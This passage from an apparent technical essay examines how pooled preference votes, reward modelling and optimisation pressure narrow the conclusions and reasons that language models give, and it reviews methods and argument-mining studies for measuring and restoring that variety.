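Pooling also affects real reward models. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, combines votes on which response was more helpful with votes on which was less harmful, and a reward model trained on both gets no information about which question the annotator was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this dataset on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful response higher for 4% of these prompts, and one trained on all the votes did so for 25%. The hidden context here is the annotator's reason for preferring a response, so the result is fairly direct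 evidence that pooling votes cast for different reasons changes which responses score well. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response. These models attributed much more of the variation to hidden context when trained on the combined votes, but they could not identify that context.

### When nobody compares two reasons for the same conclusion

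In the worked example, annotators compare the poverty argument with the price argument directly. Suppose instead that they compare each abolition response only with the response for keeping the fines. Both abolition responses win 70% of their votes, and the best fit gives both the same score, 0.85 points above the response for keeping the fines. These votes favor neither reason, so the minority reason does better than it would in a direct comparison.

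A real reward model is unlikely to stay neutral. It has to score responses that no annotator has seen, including most of what the language model writes later in training. To do so, it uses one set of parameters for all prompts and responses, so the score of one response depends on votes about others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases, in a simplified reward model that adds up weighted features of a response, where every annotator prefers one response but the best-fitting model gives the other a higher score. If shared parameters can override a unanimous vote, they can also create a difference between two reasons that no one voted on.

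That difference could come from any feature that was common in winning responses to other questions, such as length, tone or a type of argument that suited those questions. Familiarity is one likely influence. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term typicality bias for annotators' systematic preference for familiar text, and links it to well-established findings in cognitive psychology. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises that paper's evidence as showing that annotators tended to favour responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A reward model that predicted preferences perfectly would reproduce this bias, and collecting more votes would not remove it.

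Suppose, for illustration, that familiarity adds half a point to a response's score for each unit of log-probability under the base model. If the base model is ten times as likely to write the poverty response as an equally good price response, the poverty response scores 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15 points, higher and wins 76% of the votes.

Replacing human annotators with language models probably wouldn't help. Model judges also prefer text they find easy to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training hardly strengthens this preference, although it makes the model's own writing more predictable. The preference therefore seems to come mainly from the base model.

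Some of this preference is reasonable. As the same paper points out, improbable text is often defective, and responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or relevance. A text's probability also depends on both its wording and its argument, so an unusual argument in plain prose might seem more familiar than a common one in ornate prose. Typicality bias is a reason to expect annotators to mark down unusual arguments, but showing that they do requires a test that varies the argument itself, which a later section describes.

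### Right choices for the wrong reasons

When a reward model writes out its reasons before choosing between two responses, developers can in principle check and train those reasons as well as the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* explains why such models often give poor reasons for correct choices. In mathematics, a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer, but a model choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing.

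Wang and colleagues, who compared OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, use a measure called rationale consistency to assess how well a model's reasons match those of human annotators. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and used GPT-5 to break the annotators' written justifications into three to seven separate reasons per comparison. The model being tested lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model pairs the human reasons with the tested model's reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can be used only once, so a single vague remark can't match several human reasons. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the tested model recovers.

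In one comparison, a user had asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress. The annotators gave four reasons for their judgment. One response left out the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, while the other left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same response as the annotators, but o3 gave three of the four reasons and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised the chosen response for its emoji and for stating in its heading that the ads were under 100 characters. Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, and the best of the 19 models recovered only around 40% of the human reasons.

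Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21% on the HelpSteer3 comparisons and from 24% to 17% on a separate creative-writing benchmark. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, so the model often seemed to be justifying a choice it had already made.

Wang and colleagues then trained a model on a combined reward, which equals a score for matching the human reasons if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Rationale consistency rose to 37% on HelpSteer3, and the verdicts improved too. A language model trained with this reward model scored 69% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only version. Matching reasons therefore seems to teach a reward model something useful that it doesn't learn from votes alone.

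*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describe similar methods. The methods differ in where the reference reasons come from and in how they handle a reason that isn't among them.

| Method | Source of the reference reasons | Reward for matching them | Effect of extra reasons that match nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Annotators' justifications, split into separate points | Rises with the share recovered, with more credit for listing matches early | None if they come at the end of the list |
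| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Annotators' main criticisms, without those a language model considers minor | A fixed bonus if the overlap is large enough | They reduce the overlap and can cost the model its bonus |
| Chen and colleagues (RightDiff) | A Qwen language model's analysis of how the responses differ | Rises with the share recovered | They use up places on a list no longer than the reference list |

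The second method in the table also addresses the lack of written justifications in most preference datasets. It trains an additional model on the comparisons that have justifications to predict how well a critique would match human critiques. That model then supplies the reward for the comparisons without justifications. RightDiff avoids the problem by having a language model write the reasons, and it discards analyses whose verdicts disagree with the annotators' votes.

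### Whose reasons these methods restore

All three methods reward good reasons only when the verdict is right, meaning that it matches the annotators' pooled vote. A well-argued case for the response that most annotators rejected therefore earns no reward, even if the minority who preferred that response explained their reasons carefully.

Minority reasons fare better, at least in the method of Wang and colleagues. In one of their examples, a user insists that a British minister admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Only one of the three annotators complained that a response included an irrelevant discussion of metaphor, but the complaint still became one of the three points on the reference list, with the same weight as a complaint that two annotators had made. Because the procedure merges duplicates, the number of annotators who gave a reason doesn't affect its weight on the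 list.

However, a reason has to be uncontested to reach the list. The language model that prepares the list is instructed to ignore conflicting statements, so if one annotator admires an argument and another objects to it, both opinions may disappear. It is also instructed to remove subjective comments, which could include much of what people say about an argument's merits. With three annotators per comparison, a reason that one person in ten would give appears only about 27% of the time. Training on many such lists rewards a model much more for looking for the reasons that appear on nearly all of them.

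The creative-writing benchmark excludes disagreement more directly. Three annotators judged each of 350 comparisons, and Wang and colleagues removed every comparison on which they disagreed, which left 207. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs reliable answers, but the 41% it removes is where one would look for competing reasons. Even on the remaining comparisons, the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 24% to 25%. The small gain may be because the model had trained on other kinds of task. Still, judging an essay is more like judging an argument about library fines than checking code is.

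The other two methods favour shared reasons even more. One leaves out minor criticisms, and the language model that classifies them could easily label an unusual objection as minor. The other adds a model that predicts the reward. Because this model learns an average, it will tend to undervalue a kind of critique that human annotators seldom write, even when it is sound.

RightDiff provides the least evidence about minority reasons. Chen and colleagues tested it on HelpSteer3 comparisons where the annotators agreed, using reference reasons written by another Qwen model. The reward model recovered 68% of these reasons before training, 54% after training on verdicts alone, and 80% after training with the full method. This confirms that verdict-only training damages reasoning and that rewarding reasons repairs it. But the reference reasons are a language model's account of why people agreed.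 The method also has the model treat differences in style and wording as immaterial unless the user asked for them, which excludes some of the reasons that annotators actually have.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines steer annotators towards general qualities such as correctness and clarity, so a reward model may learn nothing about the price argument even if it matches an annotator's justification perfectly.

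The rise from 25% to 37% could therefore come mostly from reasons that several annotators shared, or it could include many that only one gave. HelpSteer3 contains a separate justification from each annotator, so researchers could calculate rationale consistency for each kind of reason.

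## How optimisation turns small reward gaps into lost answers

A reward model only scores responses, and how often the finished model gives each one depends on the optimisation that follows. In the earlier example, where 50% of annotators favoured the poverty argument, 20% the price argument and 30% keeping the fines, the fitted scores were 1.07, 0.64 and 0. If a model started out equally likely to give each of the three responses, optimising it at a typical setting would make it give the poverty argument about 99% of the time.

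### The formula for the trained model

The training objective takes the average reward and subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting model. If a model could take on any set of probabilities at all, exactly one set would maximise this objective:

trained probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(pressure × r(y)) / Z

The starting probability is how often the model gave response y before this stage. If it was zero, it stays at zero, so under this formula training cannot introduce an argument that the starting model never makes. The exponential turns reward into a multiplier, so at a pressure of 10, one extra point of reward makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. Z is the sum of the top line over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because of this division, a response with a fairly good score can still become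 rare if another response scores higher.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

trained odds of x over y = starting odds × exp(pressure × (r(x) − r(y)))

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer x, 40% prefer y, and the starting model gives both equally often. The Bradley-Terry gap between the two is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The exponential of ten times that gap is (60/40)^10, or about 58. The trained model therefore gives x about 98% of the time and y about 2%.

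Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two responses. Each trained probability is proportional to the starting probability times the response's share of the vote, raised to the power of the pressure. The result covers DPO as well as RLHF. Developers typically choose pressures between 10 and 100. With an even starting model, the favoured response then appears this often:

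| Share of the vote | Pressure 1 | Pressure 10 | Pressure 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.999% |

At an optimisation pressure of 1, the model would give competing responses in the same proportions as the vote. At 100, a response that wins by two percentage points displaces its rival almost as completely as one that wins by a wide margin.

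In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula and argue that low variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set. If so, more computing power, better data or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that solution. In their example, a reward gap of 0.1 at a pressure of 1,000 makes one response about 10^43 times as likely as another. The effect depends on the product of the pressure and the reward gap, so one can't compare pressures across experiments without accounting for the scale of the rewards.

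In the library example at a pressure of 10, the price argument appears in a little over 1% of responses, and a defence of the fines appears in about 2 in 100,000. A user who reads one response will almost certainly see neither. Someone who drew a hundred responses would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing the price argument and almost no chance of seeing a defence of the fines.

If annotators never compare the two arguments for abolition with each other, however, both arguments score 0.85 points above the response for keeping the fines. GX-Chen and colleagues show that responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio however strong the optimisation is. Optimisation would therefore make the minority conclusion, keeping the fines, about 4,900 times rarer relative to either argument, but would not change the ratio between the two arguments.

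A rare response can also catch up with a common one if its reward is high enough. At a pressure of 10, a response that starts out ten times rarer catches up if its reward is 0.23 points higher, which corresponds to a 56-to-44 vote in its favour. An argument that few people would think of, but that most annotators slightly prefer once they have read it, can therefore become common. But if annotators favour familiar text, as research on typicality bias suggests, the common response gains a further advantage. With the earlier illustrative bonus of half a reward point per unit of log-probability, a starting ratio of ten to one would become a million to one at the same pressure.

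### Whether conclusions or reasons disappear

The formula contains no term for conclusions or reasons, so which of them the model loses depends on which responses get different rewards. Suppose a model answers A 80% of the time, with three reasons, and B 20% of the time, with two. Suppose also that the product of pressure and reward is 2 higher for some of these answers. At a pressure of 10, this is a reward gap of 0.2, about what a 55 to 45 vote would produce. The table compares giving this extra reward to every A answer with giving it to the answers that use the most common reason on each side.

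| | Starting model | Every A answer gains 2 | Commonest reason on each side gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, commonest reason | 50% | 60.5% | 71.7% |
| A, second reason | 20% | 24.2% | 3.9% |
| A, third reason | 10% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| B, commonest reason | 15% | 2.5% | 21.5% |
| B, second reason | 5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Variety of conclusions, H(C) | 0.72 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.77 bits |
| Variety of reasons given the conclusion | 1.20 bits | 1.28 bits | 0.41 bits |
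| Variety of reasons within A alone | 1.30 bits | 1.30 bits | 0.45 bits |

When every A answer gains, B falls from 20% to about 3%, and the variety of conclusions, measured by entropy, drops by more than two thirds. The three reasons for A keep their proportions, and the variety of reasons given the conclusion rises slightly, but only because A, which has more varied reasons, now makes up nearly all the responses.

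When training makes the most common reasons more frequent, the split between A and B hardly changes. Sampling the model's verdict a thousand times would show slightly more disagreement than before training, even though the two less common reasons for A have fallen from 30% of all responses to under 6%.

The same algorithm at the same pressure produced both results. Real rewards will usually differ both between reasons and between conclusions, so which loss is worse depends on the size of each gap. The library votes suggest that the gap between conclusions tends to be wider, because people who share a conclusion vote for each other's arguments. However, even a small gap can cause a severe loss, because an answer's relative probability falls exponentially as the gap grows. At a pressure of 10, a gap of 0.43 points was enough to reduce the minority reason to about 1%.

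The formula would treat the second reason for A the same way whether it was a bad argument that annotators rightly marked down or a good one they found slightly less familiar.

### Training that misses the optimum

The formula describes the best possible solution, and real training may not reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking a small Qwen model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under the formula, the two numbers should keep their starting ratio because their rewards are equal. But in all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of pressures, the model settled on a single number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

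This result weakens the prediction that a minority reason should survive if it earns exactly as much reward as the common one. In practice, the more common response may take over anyway.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of answers to maximising average reward itself, and treats the usual explanations, too little exploration and too weak a penalty, as incomplete. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where a response is either valid or not, and attributes the loss to the fact that a network's parameters can't produce every possible set of probabilities, so training can only reach some of them. Suppose one reachable model gives varied responses with a few errors, while another gives nearly uniform responses, earns an average reward 0.02 higher, and is 1.5 units further from the starting model.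 The penalty for the extra distance is the same at every pressure, but the gain in reward is multiplied by the pressure, so the objective favours the varied model below a pressure of 75 and the uniform one above it. The paper presents this shift as a qualitative prediction.

Training can also suppress minority answers less than the formula predicts, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and a reward model may learn smaller gaps than the votes imply. The formula's predictions therefore need checking against trained models.

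### What happened to Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could follow variety through training because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model at each stage, along with the data. The study covers 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. The Think version reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Six further versions, called RL-Zero, skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of rewarded responses.

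The researchers measured how much the sixteen answers to a prompt differed in meaning by using a separate model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then averaging the distances between the lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The study uses a set of prompts called PRISM to test whether training imposes one perspective on contested topics. The PRISM rows are calculated from the scores that the paper lists for each task.

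| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | 0 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |

Both versions lost more on the value-laden prompts than on average. Most of the loss on those prompts came before preference training, even in the Instruct version, where DPO accounts for a large share of the average loss.

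The stages also affect one another. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version, which had already narrowed, and was fine-tuned again on its own broader data. On the typical task, this recovered about 40% of the variety that Think had lost. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left to lose. Since both versions finished at about the same level, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training data influence when and how sharply a model narrows, but perhaps not how much variety it ends up with.

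The RL-Zero versions kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and between 90% and 98% on PRISM. Their rewards mostly concerned tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions, so training did little to favour one answer to a PRISM prompt over another. The result is therefore consistent with the formula, even though Olmo 3's developers used no penalty for leaving the starting model in their reinforcement learning, which amounts to unlimited pressure. The RL-Zero versions also improved much less than Think, answering 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with Think's 93%.

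*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) provides a partial check using the older OLMo 2. It scores variety by how poorly a base model predicts one response after reading the others, with an adjustment that keeps gibberish from counting as variety. The score fell at every stage, so the two studies agree that fine-tuning and DPO reduce variety. The final reinforcement learning stage also reduced variety in OLMo 2 and in Olmo 3's Instruct version, but variety recovered slightly in the Think version, perhaps because so much had already been lost.

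### Similar answers and similar reasons

The distance between two answers is only a proxy for how much their reasons differ. Two defences of library fines that rest on different arguments share a topic, a verdict and much of their vocabulary, so the measure may place them close together. It may also place an argument for the fines close to an argument against them. A fall in average distance could mean that the model reaches fewer conclusions, gives fewer reasons, or now structures all its answers the same way. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but can't say which perspectives have gone. They also removed Think's written reasoning before measuring, so the study covers only final answers.

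On PRISM, the trained models' answers became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. The researchers also used a classifier to test whether pairs of answers contradict each other. On PRISM, contradiction still outweighed agreement among Think's answers, but no longer did among Instruct's. This test is closer to a measure of conclusions, and it suggests that Instruct lost more of them than Think did. However, Think's contradictions could reflect incoherence as well as genuinely different stances.

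Mathematics comes closest to separating reasons from conclusions, because every correct solution to a problem reaches the same answer. As described earlier, more than half of the variety lost in mathematics was lost among correct answers. On school mathematics problems, the effective number of distinct correct solutions was about 1.7 for the base model and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the trained models. So a model can lose different routes to an answer while getting the answer right more often. Think also kept more variety among correct answers than Instruct did, although it had lost more variety during fine-tuning, so total variety is a poor guide to this kind of loss.

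That loss makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. Doing this with sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy on these problems by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but near-identical solutions also provide no independent check on one another.

Users can't undo the narrowing by asking Think to answer without reasoning first. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, accuracy dropped by up to 32 points, but variety on PRISM barely changed.

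### Training towards one side

Olmo 3's developers trained for many goals at once, so the study can't link the loss of a particular view to a particular reward. Dierking and colleagues made that link with the one-sided training described earlier. Their 2,953 questions come from a benchmark called CDEval and cover six cultural dimensions. One question about attitudes to uncertainty, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested both copies on questions kept out of training, including all those about work and family.

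Averaged over the twelve copies of Llama 3.1, the results for supervised fine-tuning were:

| Share of new questions on which the model | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side without instructions | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which option matches each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

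The 50% comes from averaging over copies trained in opposite directions. The first row shows default collapse, and the second shows the loss of steerability. Recognition training restored steerability, but its prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so part of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. The default also did not survive in all twelve copies; in one, the share of trained-side answers fell to 35%.

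DPO can make a model almost stop choosing one side of a question without removing its ability to recognise and follow that side. GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the trained side at every optimisation pressure the researchers tried. It could still recognise and follow either side on more than 80% of questions at the lowest pressure, but on fewer than 25% at the highest.

The loss looks worse on multiple-choice questions than in ordinary prose. The researchers also had Llama answer in its own words and asked another model to rate each answer's stance from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Before fine-tuning, Llama averaged 6.3 when told to take the side that training opposed. Near the end of fine-tuning, it picked the requested option on almost no multiple-choice questions, but its prose still leaned towards the requested side, at 4.9. The ratings measure only stance, so they don't show whether the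 model's arguments were as varied as before.

### Disagreement among raters

Dierking and colleagues used reward models to test whether optimisation exaggerates a majority. They simulated divided raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With 25% reversed, the reward models still scored the majority's side higher on at least 83% of new questions. Under the strongest optimisation pressure, the language model took the majority's side by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous raters.

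With 45% reversed, the default went to the trained side 70% of the time. The formula alone predicts near-total collapse here too, since a 55 to 45 vote implies a reward gap of 0.20 and the researchers used a pressure of 1,000. But the reward models had learned a typical gap of 0.01 or less. Even with a quarter reversed, the typical gaps were between 0.03 and 0.26, compared with the 1.10 implied by the votes. The reward models had trained for only six or seven steps on a couple of hundred comparisons, with one comparison per question. A developer with far more data may get gaps closer to those the votes imply. Calculations like the one that turns 60 to 40 into 98 to 2 assume that the reward model has fitted the votes fully.

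The percentages also need some caution, because the researchers scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the two answer letters. After RLHF, the models trained on unanimous preferences put less than half of their probability on those letters on average, so the percentages often compare two answers that the model was unlikely to give in that form. In free text, the default did move further towards the trained side as pressure rose, as the formula predicts. Steerability didn't follow pressure in the same way, since all the models became harder to steer during training and those trained at weak pressure ended up among the hardest.

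A smaller test with Pew Research Center survey questions suggests that the effects extend to politics. Before training, Llama already gave the answer favoured by very liberal Democrats on 82% of questions where they and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities. It could follow instructions to answer as either group on only 46%, so much of the difficulty existed before the training. Training towards one group reduced that share to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%.

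In all of these experiments the training signal favoured some conclusions over others, as in the entropy example, where every A answer gains. An experiment on the other case would favour one argument over another when both lead to the same choice.

### Adding variety back

One way to repair the damage is to change the penalty. The divergence from the starting model consists of two parts, cross-entropy minus entropy. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives responses that the starting model would find improbable, so penalising it discourages strange text. Entropy measures the variety of the model's own responses. The usual penalty gives both parts the same weight. Slocum and colleagues separate them in a method they call Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

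average reward + a × entropy − b × cross-entropy

With raters who prefer one of two responses, the trained probability of each is proportional to

(starting probability)^(b/a) × (share of the vote)^(1/a)

Setting a and b both to 1 divided by the pressure reproduces ordinary training. Raising a alone flattens the probabilities. If a goes from 0.1 to 0.2 while b stays at 0.1, the odds between any two responses become their square root, and the 98 to 2 split becomes 88 to 12. If a is 1, the model's probabilities match the raters' vote shares, apart from the remaining influence of the starting model.

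This method needs no list of perspectives, so it can bring back reasons as well as conclusions. It also brings back everything else that training had made rare, including mistakes and clumsy phrasing. Slocum and colleagues find that quality falls when a is large and that a middle setting works best. They suggest that one cause is noise in the votes. Raters of HH-RLHF, the dataset they used, disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error, which exaggerating the majority helps to remove.

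Soft Preference Learning was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against the usual way of getting more varied text, which is to raise the temperature. Temperature is a setting that evens out the probabilities of the possible next words. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three variety measures. One variety measure used a language model to rate how far responses disagreed logically, and another used one to rate how far their content differed, but neither counted the different reasons given for the same conclusion.

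The mathematics results are more relevant to reasons. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem for which most preferred solutions use classical constructions and a minority use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that uses only the majority method will fail however many attempts it makes. In their tests, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, the more varied model solved 10% more. An uncommon approach is worth keeping for when the common one fails, and in mathematics a program can detect that failure.

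GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, sets a threshold for a good response and gives rarer responses above it just enough extra reward to cancel their starting disadvantage. On the task with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers almost equally often. In a test with open-ended chat prompts, the number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 under the comparable ordinary method to between 4.1 and 4.6. Variety of meaning, measured by distance, didn't improve. The method could protect a minority reason that scores above the threshold, but it gives no extra reward to one that falls just below.

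### Setting how often each perspective appears

Dierking and colleagues propose a more direct approach. A developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises the usual objective while keeping the model's mix of perspectives close to that target. Their first theorem describes the best solution when each response belongs to exactly one perspective:

new probability of y = ordinary trained probability of y × (new share of y's perspective / its ordinary share)

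The method multiplies the probability of every response within a perspective by the same number, so it changes how often each perspective appears but keeps the proportions of responses within each one as ordinary training left them.

A second theorem shows that the new shares are a compromise between the ordinary shares and the target, whose weights the developer sets. If the two count equally and the target is 50–50, a model that ordinary training left at 98 to 2 moves to 88 to 12. If the penalty for missing the target is fixed, a perspective included in the target never vanishes entirely, however strongly training pushes for reward.

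The entropy example shows that this method can repair some changes but not others. Suppose the perspectives are A and B and the target is the original 80 to 20 split, enforced exactly. If training had favoured every A answer, the method would restore all five starting percentages, because the proportions within A and within B never changed. The table shows what happens if training had favoured the most common reason on each side, along with the effect of doubling the weight on entropy for comparison.

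| | Starting model | After ordinary training | With doubled weight on entropy | With conclusions reset to 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, commonest reason | 50% | 71.7% | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| A, second reason | 20% | 3.9% | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| A, third reason | 10% | 1.9% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B, commonest reason | 15% | 21.5% | 26.6% | 19.1% |
| B, second reason | 5% | 1.0% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Variety of conclusions | 0.72 bits | 0.77 bits | 0.91 bits | 0.72 bits |
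| Variety of reasons given the conclusion | 1.20 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.41 bits |

Resetting the conclusions does not restore the minority reasons, even though the model then answers A and B at exactly the target rates. Doubling the weight on entropy recovers most of the lost variety of reasons, but makes B more common than it was before training.

The practical version of the method, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts involve a given dimension and another to score where each response falls between that dimension's two ends. It pools the responses to all those prompts before comparing them with the target, because estimating the mix for each prompt separately would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by always giving one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, which would leave each question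 with only one answer.

Dierking and colleagues ran a preliminary test in two settings, each with a reward for one side of one dimension and a target for a different dimension. The model moved towards the rewarded side and closer to the target. This shows the two goals can coexist when they concern different subjects, but they are harder to reconcile when the reward opposes a conclusion the target is meant to protect.

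The theorem allows perspectives to be reasons rather than conclusions. A developer could define "abolish the fines because they hurt poor families" and "abolish the fines because a fine works like a price" as separate perspectives, and the method would control their shares directly. But a scale from one side to the other can't distinguish them, since both are at the same end. The developer would need a list of reasons for each question, a judge that could recognise them in any wording, and a rule for responses that give several. Pooling would also be harder, because attitudes to uncertainty recur across many questions, whereas an argument about library fines may apply to only one. The method could protect only the reasons on the list, and the list is most likely to omit reasons that few people give.

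## Counting arguments in human and AI essays

Argument mining is the usual way to list the reasons people give. A person or a model first writes down the main claim of each text and the reasons given for it. A judge then compares these statements in pairs and groups those that make the same point. The size of each group shows how common the point is.

Each step can lose a rare reason or invent one. If the extractor skips a reason that only one person gave, no other text contains it. A lenient judge merges an unusual reason with a common one, and a strict judge counts two wordings of a common reason as two rare reasons.

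### Key point analysis

Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, introduced what has become the standard task, key point analysis. A key point is a short statement that sums up many arguments on one side of a question, and its score is the number of arguments that match it. On whether to ban homeschooling, their summary looks like this:

| Side | Key point | Matching arguments |
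|---|---|---|
| For a ban | Children need mainstream schools to develop social skills | 61 |
| For a ban | Parents are not qualified teachers | 20 |
| For a ban | Nobody can regulate or standardise homeschooling | 15 |
| For a ban | Mainstream schools teach better | 9 |
| Against | Parents should be free to choose | 28 |
| Against | Homeschooling suits children with exceptional, religious or medical needs | 25 |
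| Against | Homeschooling can follow the child's own pace | 21 |
| Against | Mainstream schools have a lot of violence and bullying | 21 |
| Against | The home is a good place to learn | 13 |
| Against | Parents can pay more attention to their child | 7 |

The researchers took 250 short arguments on each of 28 topics from an existing collection. A professional debater wrote up to seven key points per side without reading the arguments, choosing those most likely to occur to ordinary contributors. Eight annotators then matched arguments to key points, and a match counted only if at least 60% of them voted for it.

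The debater's key points covered 72.5% of the arguments. Another 4.7% matched none of the points, including the objection that cloning humans would worsen overpopulation. The annotators couldn't agree on the remaining 22.8%. One of these arguments was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views shield their children from any others. Some annotators matched it to the point about regulation and some to the point about unqualified parents, but neither point refers to a child's exposure to other views.

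Finally, the researchers discarded every key point with fewer than three matching arguments, which removed 135 of the 378. This cutoff makes sense for a dataset meant to train matching software, which needs examples. But with about 115 arguments on each side, the cutoff also removes any reason that only one or two contributors gave.

Automated systems have similar thresholds. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of system. The first type writes key points, then matches arguments to them. The second type groups the arguments, then summarises each group. One system of the first type ranks candidate key points by how many arguments match them. Systems of the second type leave groups below a minimum size out of the summary, and one of them then adds the leftover arguments to the most similar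 group. An unusual argument would then count as support for a common one. The usual coverage score doesn't penalise this, because it measures only how many of the reference key points a summary captures.

### What the tools miss

Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, tested several systems on the homeschooling dataset's successor, a citizen consultation about COVID-19 policy, and Perspectrum, a collection from debate websites. The systems were generally worse at matching arguments to key points when the test included only the key points with the fewest arguments. ChatGPT did worse on these rare points in all three datasets. But one system trained specifically to match arguments did almost as well on Perspectrum's rare points as on its common ones, so the drop isn't inevitable.

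The rare arguments also seemed to contain something new. In the consultation, 64% of the noun phrases in arguments for less common key points never appeared in arguments for the common ones. The figure was 40% for Perspectrum and 17% for the dataset whose rarest key points had already been removed. New words can restate an old argument, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the number of new reasons.

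Later studies have found errors in both directions. In *ArgCMV*, Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2025) had a language model extract the key points for a dataset of Reddit debates. Two checkers found that it had missed at least one key point in about 16% and 17% of the arguments they read, although they often disagreed about which arguments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) similarly found that models summarising 1,000 opinions from the public represented self-described minority views less well than other views.

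Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, found the opposite error when they asked twelve models how many distinct opinions a paragraph contained. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 72% of the answers were too high, because the models mistook new wording for a new opinion. People also found the task hard and gave the exact number only 44% of the time. In a second task, which required matching a passage to the opinion it expressed, models were better at tracking conclusions than reasons. The best model picked the correct side of the debate 95% of the time and the correct opinion 85% of the time. One passage defended trophy hunting because it pays for conservation, and models easily confused this with the argument that it benefits local communities.

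Even the human reference lists are unreliable. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, had people check the groups in the standard dataset and found that only 68% of the arguments assigned to a key point shared its reasoning. On one topic, two thirds of the arguments listed as matching no key point did match one. The checkers also judged nearly half of the key points redundant.

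Removing redundancy can also remove reasons. In an example about compulsory childhood vaccination, a checker merged the points about protecting others and preventing the spread of disease into "Child vaccination saves lives". But someone who thinks parents should decide what is good for their own child could accept compulsion for the sake of other people's children. Shi and Cocarascu's improved dataset also leaves "isolated" ideas unmatched, so the summary can still omit an argument that only one person makes.

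### The Argument Collapse study

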